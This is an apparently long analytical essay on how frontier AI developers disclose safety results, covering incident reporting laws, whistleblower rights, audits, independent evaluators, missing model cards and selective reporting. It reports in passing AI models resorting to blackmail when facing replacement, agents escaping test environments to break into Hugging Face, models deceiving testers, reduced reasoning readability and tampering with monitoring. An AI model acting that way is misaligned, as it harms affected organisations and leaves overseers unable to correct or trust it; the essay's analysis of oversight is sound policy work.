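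Some admissions also advertise the product. OpenAI introduced Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and in the next sentence said it was the company's first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A bank that wants to find flaws in its own software may see that as a reason to buy the model. If admitting a danger attracts customers, developers whose models lack the danger have a motive to claim it. If 10% of them did so in the example above, readers would see 80 false admissions alongside the 60 true ones, and the chance that an admission was true would fall from 88% to 43%.

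The monitoring statement is much less open to this suspicion, since it is hard to think of a customer who wants a model that is better at evading supervision. The blackmail result lies in between. It made the model look clever as well as untrustworthy, and Anthropic softened it by explaining that the testers had left the model only blackmail or accepting its replacement. Given other options, Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic later tested 16 models and emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own. Admitting a fault does a company less harm if its competitors share it.

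A developer can sincerely admit a problem and still leave out important details. OpenAI wrote in its summary that Astra's monitorability "has decreased", but Gizmodo found the phrase "a substantial decrease" in the system card. The summary also omitted a design change that worried several safety experts. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used "looped Transformers", in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra than that competitors might extend the method until humans could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

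The two disclosures also differ in how voluntary they were. No American state had a frontier AI disclosure law in force when Anthropic published the Opus 4 card, so Anthropic deserves the credit for what it disclosed. By the time OpenAI released Astra, California's law had been in effect for eight months and may have encouraged some of OpenAI's candour.

### Setting an example

Anthropic published its framework first to encourage other companies to do the same, hoping that their policies would become an industry standard or the basis for laws. It calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic claims considerable success, citing the rival frameworks and the laws that followed. GovAI broadly supports this account, and describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union.

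If that is right, voluntary disclosure gave legislators a tested form to copy, and they might have written worse laws without it. It is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed, because governments were also pressing companies to make such commitments, as they did around the Seoul summit in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that another part of the plan failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but the evidence was too ambiguous.

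A company that voluntarily follows another's example can later stop. In May 2025 Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead at Anthropic, told Fortune that the company wanted to put pressure on "all the labs" to improve safety. A month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Anthropic has since loosened some of its own promises. Its published plans for reducing risk are now goals that it grades itself on, "rather than being hard commitments". GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but adds that the overall effect depends partly on how other companies react.

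Bad examples can spread too, which is why Astra's design caused such concern. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

### Would a duty to prove safety discourage the search for danger?

Redwood Research, which has no product to defend, offers one argument for caution about new disclosure duties. It wants companies to publish risk reports but objects to making safety cases the focus of disclosure. It argues that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe enough start looking for reasons why it is, under pressure to make the company look good. Redwood expects that the company would probably carry on even if they couldn't make that case, so the likely outcome is a bad safety case and fewer employees looking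 for evidence of risk.

A risk report, as Redwood uses the term, would collect the strongest evidence on both sides. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff, and any risk the company lacked the evidence to rule out, and it could leave the final judgement to readers.

Economists have found a similar effect in ordinary product markets. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure is better for information firms already have, but firms may gather more information if they can keep quiet about bad results. Suppose half of all products are safe and worth $100 to a buyer, half are risky and worth $60, and a test that tells them apart costs $5. An untested product sells for the average, $80. If a firm must publish whatever it finds, a tested product also sells for $80 on average, so the firm loses $5 by testing. If it can stay silent about a bad result and still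 charge $80, a tested product sells for $90 on average, so the firm gains $5 by testing. Buyers may become suspicious and pay less for products with no published result, but that gives firms even more reason to seek a good result.

The advantage disappears if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless, because they gain nothing by hiding a risk. A law could also require testing as well as publication. Even a small fraction of trusting buyers reduces firms' incentive to disclose voluntarily, according to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*.

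Redwood itself raises the main objection to its preference for risk reports, which is that companies control the evidence and can avoid looking for more. A company that has to prove safety and cannot should naturally stop, but if it only has to report what it knows, the same lack of evidence may sound like permission to continue. Redwood agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers. It wants them to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and perhaps to include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. But it doubts that a failed safety case would be enough to trigger strong action.

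Redwood's defence of discretion is narrower than Google's. Redwood would let companies begin with voluntary trials in which they kept full control of the information. But it wants the eventual reports to contain all the significant evidence about risk, and it would accept a legal requirement to publish them. Ideally, outsiders working inside the company would write the reports, though Redwood also warns that employees who expect an outsider to publish whatever looks bad may stop sharing it with one another.

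## The case for taking that decision out of developers' hands

Critics of voluntary disclosure argue that a party with a stake in a judgement should not choose the evidence for it. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said in Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to US Senate leaders that the companies' commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

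The critics disagree about the remedy. Some want laws that specify what developers must report, some want protection for employees who speak up, and some want outside evaluators with the right to publish what they find.

### Legal duties to report

AI developers know far more than governments about what their models can do and how they fail. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the think tank Institute for Law and AI, base their case for compulsory incident reports on this "knowledge gap". They expect the gap to widen because developers will probably use their most capable models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards, before releasing them. They also think evidence from real incidents could settle some of the disagreement among experts about how dangerous the technology is.

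Incidents are a hard case for voluntary disclosure because, as in Dye's model, outsiders often don't know whether there is anything to report. Suppose 10 of 100 developers have had a serious incident and none reports it. Outsiders should then put the chance that any given developer has had one at 10%. If a legal duty led eight of the ten to report, two of the 92 silent developers, or about 2%, would be hiding an incident. Outsiders would learn of eight incidents and have more reason to believe that a silent developer had nothing to report.

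A legal duty would also be fairer to candid companies. Without one, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a company that volunteers details of an incident attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps them to itself.

Their main example is the break-in at Hugging Face. They argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report it, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly cover incidents that have already caused injury or enormous losses. The only other category covers incidents in which a model deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody could tell whether the break-in qualified without the kind of detail a report is supposed to provide.

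Arnold and Llerena propose that developers instead report whatever is most likely to change outsiders' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. A developer could send a brief notice while it dealt with the problem and a full report later. For the Hugging Face break-in, they would want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the agents' instructions had pushed them towards cheating, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before.

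The main weakness of legal duties is that a company can comply without revealing much. Existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem in financial auditing, where auditors who focus on procedure can miss company-wide problems. Arnold and Llerena propose an agency with the power to refine the reporting rules and investigate incidents. Such an agency would need officials who know what to ask, but Brundage and colleagues observe that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough technical experts.

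A badly drafted disclosure duty could also discourage companies from looking for risks, the problem that Polinsky and Shavell identified. To prevent this, Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments and let companies combine some findings into anonymous reports, so that looking for risks doesn't put a company at a disadvantage.

Even a detailed report may never reach the public, because some state laws restrict what agencies can share about companies' internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to share more, including with the public where appropriate, while assuring companies that trade secrets will stay private. Officials would then make some of the publication decisions that developers make now.

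### Protected channels for staff

Employees can warn about dangers that legislators did not think to include in disclosure requirements. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this case in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously, including four current OpenAI employees.

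The signatories argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to tell governments what they knew about their systems' risks. Until governments oversaw the companies effectively, employees would be among the few people who could hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

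They asked the companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that employees had already earned;
- to create a verifiably anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

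The fourth request is the most contentious, but the signatories qualified it. They accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first. A company could therefore reduce the risk of public disclosures by creating such a channel.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. They want federal law to protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if no one has broken a law. A Senate bill that would do this was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal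 AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues think that without such a law, an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government might have had no protection.

The best argument for protecting staff is that a company can keep a secret only if everyone who knows it stays quiet. Suppose 20 employees know about a serious problem and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 5%, that figure would rise to about 64%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because employees who fear the same manager tend to stay silent together. But a developer that expects exposure has less reason to publish a false reassurance.

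Employees often see only part of what their company is doing. Someone who ran a hacking test knows the result, but may not know about a safeguard that another team added later. A sincere warning can therefore be wrong, and the evidence that would correct it may be confidential. Employees can also have a financial interest, such as shares, or a grievance. The signatories did not say who should decide whether a company's internal process had failed, which leaves the decision largely to the person who wants to publish.

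Retaliation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary discipline. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

### Evaluators who can publish what they find

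Outside researchers who test AI models without a contract can choose their own questions, but companies' terms of service may forbid the work. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbor" for such testing, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes a safe harbor as a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules of engagement. It would not help them examine the company's unreleased models or internal records.

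Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in developers, because many important details are confidential for good reasons and only experts can interpret them. They therefore propose audits in which outsiders examine these details in confidence and publish their conclusions. This answers the trade-secrets argument better than a duty to publish, since a company can show sensitive material to an auditor without revealing it to competitors.

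They describe four levels of audit, with very uncertain costs:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, with and without some safeguards, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | More of the system's workings, samples of logs, records of decisions, and staff | Undisclosed training runs; problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
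| 3. High | Several years | All models and any company process, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors at the first level would take most of what a company told them at face value, while those at the second could detect if it had published only its favourable test results. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

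They also suggest ways to discover what a company has kept from its auditors. Auditors could check how the company uses its computing power, since a large unexplained amount might mean an undisclosed model. They could inspect randomly chosen logs, compare public documents with private ones, and offer employees a protected way to report omissions, or even a reward for doing so. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as Grossman's buyers do when a seller says nothing about a box of apples.

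An auditor's pay should not depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues do not think that is enough, because an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of being rehired. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They want research into ways to pay auditors that don't make them directly dependent on money from the companies they examine, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and those companies, and a supervisory body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

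In September 2026, after several AI executives had endorsed embedded evaluation, a group of evaluation organisations set out terms for it in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had also endorsed the Right to Warn letter.

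The signatories want several evaluation organisations inside each company, with the same access as its own senior risk assessors and private conversations with its staff. Evaluators would have full editorial control, direct contact with the board, and protection from lawsuits or loss of funding over unflattering findings. They would disclose their methods, access and conflicts of interest.

The signatories want more published than Brundage and colleagues, who would accept a summary or redacted report for the public, with the full text going to the board and in some cases to regulators. The signatories want evaluators to release their evidence as well as their findings, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only "critical interests" in areas such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Intellectual property could still cover a great deal, and the signatories did not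 specify who would settle a dispute over it.

Evaluators still depend on the company for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in, but acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four evaluators access on differing terms, some of which let OpenAI choose which staff the evaluators could interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

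The evaluators have interests too, and some of the signatories work for organisations that would carry out the evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that the Forum's members share funders and exchange staff with the AI industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he examines AEF-1, the standard for evaluators that the signatories hold up as an example. He finds that its employment check misses pending job offers, so an evaluator could be hoping to join the company under review. Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic who dismisses predictions of human extinction as "crank claims", but his point about job offers holds whatever one thinks of them.

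A weak test is also uninformative when an independent evaluator runs it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

### The facts in dispute

Many critics want more than one of these remedies. William Saunders left OpenAI because he no longer trusted AI companies to make responsible decisions by themselves. He then signed the Right to Warn letter, and in his Senate testimony he also supported mandatory transparency and an independent oversight body (Saunders, 2024). The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the government license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).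 Evaluators with a legal right to access would have less need to stay on good terms with the company.

How urgently legal duties are needed depends partly on how much and what kind of material developers omit. Their discretion does little harm if they withhold mainly weapons recipes and genuine trade secrets, but the case for legal duties is much stronger if they also withhold bad results.

Another question is whether published claims hold up when someone who has seen the private evidence checks them. A million-dollar audit would mostly provide reassurance if the claims nearly always hold up. But if they often fail, requiring developers to publish more would give readers more unreliable claims.

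The value of such checks depends on who controls the checkers, including who selects and pays them and who can delete parts of their reports. Evaluators would have a stronger case if they could point to findings they had published against a company's wishes.

People also disagree about which source reveals problems first. Defenders of voluntary disclosure can cite OpenAI's early notice about Astra, while critics can reply that the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the victim. Protecting employees is more valuable if they often know about a problem well before anyone announces it.

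It is also unclear whether requiring disclosure produces more information or only more paperwork. Comparing developers' disclosures before and after California's law took effect in January 2026 would be hard to interpret, because that same year models became more capable, serious incidents occurred and AI received much more press attention. Any of these might have led companies to publish more without a law.

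## What developers leave unpublished

Outsiders can count the safety results they expected AI developers to publish but could not find, though they cannot tell how many results were withheld. The largest such count covers Chinese companies. Other studies score American and Chinese developers on what they promise to publish, or on how much they reveal about their models. Some omissions are harder to measure because everything the developer published is true.

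### Chinese models without a published result

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The Indian Express reports that the firm found a published safety result for only 31 of the models (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1%) had one by the day of launch, so most of the published results appeared after launch.

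According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They counted it as disclosure if a document gave a number or a substantive conclusion about matters such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model or trained it to be safe did not count, and a result for the main model did not count for its other sizes and versions.

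That last rule lowers the percentage. If a developer releases a model in ten sizes and publishes tests of the largest, SemiAnalysis records one result for ten releases, although readers have learned something about the other nine. The count also includes 116 research models, and it begins more than two years before Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework. Readers cannot tell from a single figure for the whole period whether Chinese developers have recently become more open. SemiAnalysis also warned against ranking the nine companies by percentage, because the companies name and count versions differently.

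The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, but stressed that the companies may have tested those models privately. DeepSeek, for example, says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an external programme in which CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, invited companies to submit models for testing in June and July 2026. A company could take part without mentioning the result in the model's own documents.

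SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyber attacks, biology and loss of control, which are among the main risks named in American developers' frameworks. This finding depends much less on how one counts versions. A company could fill the gap by publishing one good report on its best model.

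Chinese developers do publish some unflattering results. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* (Colville), by an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds technical papers that describe agents exploiting network access their test environments allowed, in some cases crashing the company's internal systems. None of the papers describes an agent escaping from a properly secured environment or causing a security incident at another organisation. Readers cannot tell whether such incidents never happened or the companies left them out.

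Companies do not always decide alone what to disclose. Z.ai published a list of software flaws found by its model GLM-5.3 and said the flaws were all already public. It later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Colville takes this as a sign that even a Chinese company that wants to disclose something needs the government's permission.

### The nearest American comparison

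SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents with some of their major models, but the share of their releases with such documents would depend heavily on whether the count included small models, updates and research versions, as SemiAnalysis's count for China did.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest available comparison, though it scores companies instead of releases. It assessed 13 developers on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could disclose. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

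The leading American and Chinese companies look fairly similar on this measure. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the same middle group as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the group averaged 36. American companies as a whole scored slightly higher than the others. But the index covers much more than safety, including training data, energy use and effects on the economy, so it cannot show whether American companies publish safety results more often.

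Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published some results on their models' capabilities and risks, but often too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

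The average had fallen by almost a third from 58 in 2024, but the drop doesn't show how much less companies published, because the indicators and participation had both changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report, and these reports revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did not submit reports, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves.

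Even so, a harder test probably does not explain the whole decline, because the companies' scores fell by different amounts. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6 and OpenAI 14, while Meta dropped from 60 to 31. Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

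The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) looks at companies' safety practices more broadly, using evidence up to 8 November 2025. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that even the strongest companies lacked independent oversight and concrete safeguards, and that the rest were "far behind on basic transparency and governance obligations". The index covers both what companies do and what they disclose, so a poor result may reflect missing precautions as well as missing documents.

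### What the frameworks promise to publish

A developer is easier to hold to account for not publishing a result if it promised to publish it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what 12 companies had promised. They scored each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

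A framework scored 0% on a criterion that it did not mention, 25% if it addressed the criterion partially, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "we will" earned more than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

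The companies scored between 0% and 77% on transparency of evaluation results. Anthropic scored highest because it had committed to share summaries with the public, the government, its staff and its board. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to inform government authorities about certain dangerous models but did not commit to publishing the results.

All 12 companies scored 0% on a related criterion because none had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. An evaluator who wanted that freedom had to negotiate for it, and readers could not assume from a company's framework that evaluators had it. The scores don't prove that any company had interfered with a report.

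The study covers only promises, and a company may do less or more than it promised. xAI scored 75% for its commitment to disclose its risk assessments to the public, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers disclose a competing interest, since their employer, the nonprofit SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Their score for Anthropic is out of date because it is based on a version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

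Companies can also remove a number they used to publish. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds once referred to AI that substantially accelerated AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 of the framework changed the comparison to "historical rates" and dropped the example. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to drop a badly chosen number, and that its internal practice may not have changed. But Google gave outsiders no clear explanation, and they lost a figure they could have used to check its later claims.

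### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Three releases in 2025 made missing documents a public issue. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card or system card. By SemiAnalysis's standard, none of the three had a published safety result at launch.

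Of the three, Grok 4 is the clearest example of a developer withholding results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said soon after the release that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Readers who knew this had good reason to take xAI's silence as a sign of bad results. With GPT-4.1, readers could not be sure how much testing OpenAI had thought necessary.

xAI published a card for Grok 4 on 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the release. It also completed its safety framework that month. An earlier draft had included specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded them. The final version left the thresholds out. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI removed them because of Grok 4 or had already decided that they were poor measures, and this is why an explanation would have been useful.

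The final framework was also weaker on outside testing. In the draft, xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them, but in the final version it said only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. xAI did publish model cards for later models, including Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1, before the end of 2025.

OpenAI made an exception for GPT-4.1 by releasing it without a system card, which left the company to decide which models needed one. A month later, in May 2025, it opened a web page for safety results. It published Astra's system card on the day of release, but Astra was a flagship model, so this does not show what OpenAI would now do with a model it considered less important.

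Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, along with a separate report on the tests its framework required. This was much more than it had published when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the framework still does not commit Google to publishing such reports, so readers depend on Google choosing to continue.

### Results with or without safeguards

Developers can test a model with its safeguards on, as ordinary customers would use it, or with some or all of them removed. The results can be very different. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, argue that either result can mislead when a developer publishes it alone.

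Suppose two models each complete 5% of a set of dangerous tasks with their safeguards on. With the safeguards off, one completes 10% and the other 80%. If the developers publish only the results with safeguards on, the models look equally safe. But the model that scored 80% would be far more dangerous if someone stole it or found a reliable jailbreak.

If a developer published only the results of tests run without safeguards, readers would learn that the second model was capable of great harm, but not that its safeguards stopped almost all of it. Someone deciding whether to allow the model on public sale needs the results with and without safeguards to work out how much the safeguards achieve.

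Bowen and colleagues reviewed leading developers' safety disclosures and found that the developers rarely tested models in both conditions. The developers also used different methods and often described their results too vaguely to guide policy. The review dates from early 2025, before the much longer system cards and risk reports of 2026, so it does not show how common the omission is now.

In its evidence on Astra, OpenAI reported how often GPT-5.6 Sol attacked tempting targets without its production safeguards. Customers would also want to know how often the safeguards would have stopped those attacks, but the refusal rates OpenAI published don't show this because they come from a different task.

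The result without safeguards is especially important when a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the safeguards away. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have released the weights of leading models. A high refusal rate for such a model describes the version the developer released, which users may change.

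One reason not to publish everything is that details of what a model can do without safeguards might help an attacker decide which model to steal or jailbreak. Bowen and colleagues therefore recommend requiring developers to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, with minimum standards for what developers tell the public. In most cases, a developer could publish two percentages without revealing the dangerous tasks themselves.

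Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 frameworks they examined set a measurable requirement for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A reader who learns that a model's safeguards fail in 5% of attempts therefore can't tell whether the developer considers this acceptable, except by seeing whether it releases the model.

### The best of many attempts

A developer can also mislead readers with an accurate score if it tests many times and publishes only the best result. Scores vary by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time and some question sets happen to suit it better. When the attempts are equally good, picking the highest score mostly means picking the luckiest attempt.

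Suppose a model can answer half of all possible questions of a certain kind, and each test uses 100 new ones. Its scores will average 50%, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average) of 5 percentage points. If the developer runs ten such tests, the chance that all ten scores fall below a given level is the chance for one score raised to the tenth power. For this to be 50%, each score must have a 93.3% chance of falling below the level. On a normal curve, that level is 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, or 57.5%.

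So half the time, the best of ten scores is at least 1.5 standard deviations too high. Its average is almost the same, at 1.54, which here means a score of about 58%. The exaggeration grows quickly at first and then more slowly:

| Number of equally good attempts | Average excess of the best one, in standard deviations | Average best score if the true score is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 53% |
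| 5 | 1.16 | 56% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 58% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 59% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 63% |

On a test of bad behaviour, a lower score makes a model look better. A model that cheats in half of all cases would appear to cheat in about 42% if its developer published only the lowest of ten results. The developer could correct this error by testing the chosen version once more on new questions and publishing that result, whatever it was. It could also publish the average and the number of tests it ran.

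*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, documents private testing on Chatbot Arena, a popular website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

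Some of the gain from choosing the best version was probably genuine, because the versions differed in quality. But the researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model and got different scores, so luck plays a part. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard. The site's operators disputed the conclusions and argued that it was not unfair if one company chose to submit more versions than another. The study does show that large companies have run many private tests and published few of them when the rules allowed it. But Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not safety, so the study does not show that developers select their safety results in the same way.

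Developers have good reason to report a model's highest score on tests of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Publishing only the 5% figure would understate the danger from a persistent attacker. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts any score is based on, whether it makes the model look better or worse.

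Published results often omit even basic facts about how a test was run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test was missing. When a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

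Readers can rarely compare one report with another either, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, not only safety tests. They also come from results that others had compiled, so the original documents may contain some of the missing details.

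### Models that nobody outside can use

A developer may never write a system card for a model it doesn't release. The studies in this section don't cover such models either, because SemiAnalysis counted releases and Wan and colleagues scored companies on their flagship models. A developer could publish a full report on every product and do well in both studies without mentioning a more capable model that its own staff were using.

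Outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists, so they may not notice that its card is missing. Anthropic chose to mention its unreleased Model 2 in its August risk report, and METR has examined unreleased models on terms it agreed with their developers.

Internal use of a model can still harm people outside the company, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A developer may also use an unreleased model to write software for its next model or help test that model. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the models they use internally. But readers would still need the test results to know what the company found.

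Leaving out unreleased models can also distort what the public learns from the released ones. Suppose a developer trains five models, finds that two of them deceive their testers, and releases the other three with accurate system cards. Readers who see only the three that passed may conclude that the developer's training methods reliably produce honest models, although the methods failed two times out of five. The developer was right not to release the two deceptive models, but other companies that use similar methods would have good reason to want to know about them.

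## How published claims compare with the private evidence

Readers of a safety document can rarely compare it with the material behind it. METR has made this comparison several times for Anthropic, reading confidential versions of the company's risk reports and publishing its opinion of them. It has criticized Anthropic's evidence more than the company's conclusions about catastrophic risk. But in one important case, Anthropic expressed more confidence publicly than it did privately.

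### A speed-up of almost two

That case concerns the August 2026 risk report and a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The worry is that models will help build their successors faster than anyone can check them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions, which took effect in July. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the automation of research, rather than more computing power or other resources, must be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

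Anthropic crosses the threshold when AI helps it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so a company can cross it while the danger is still low.

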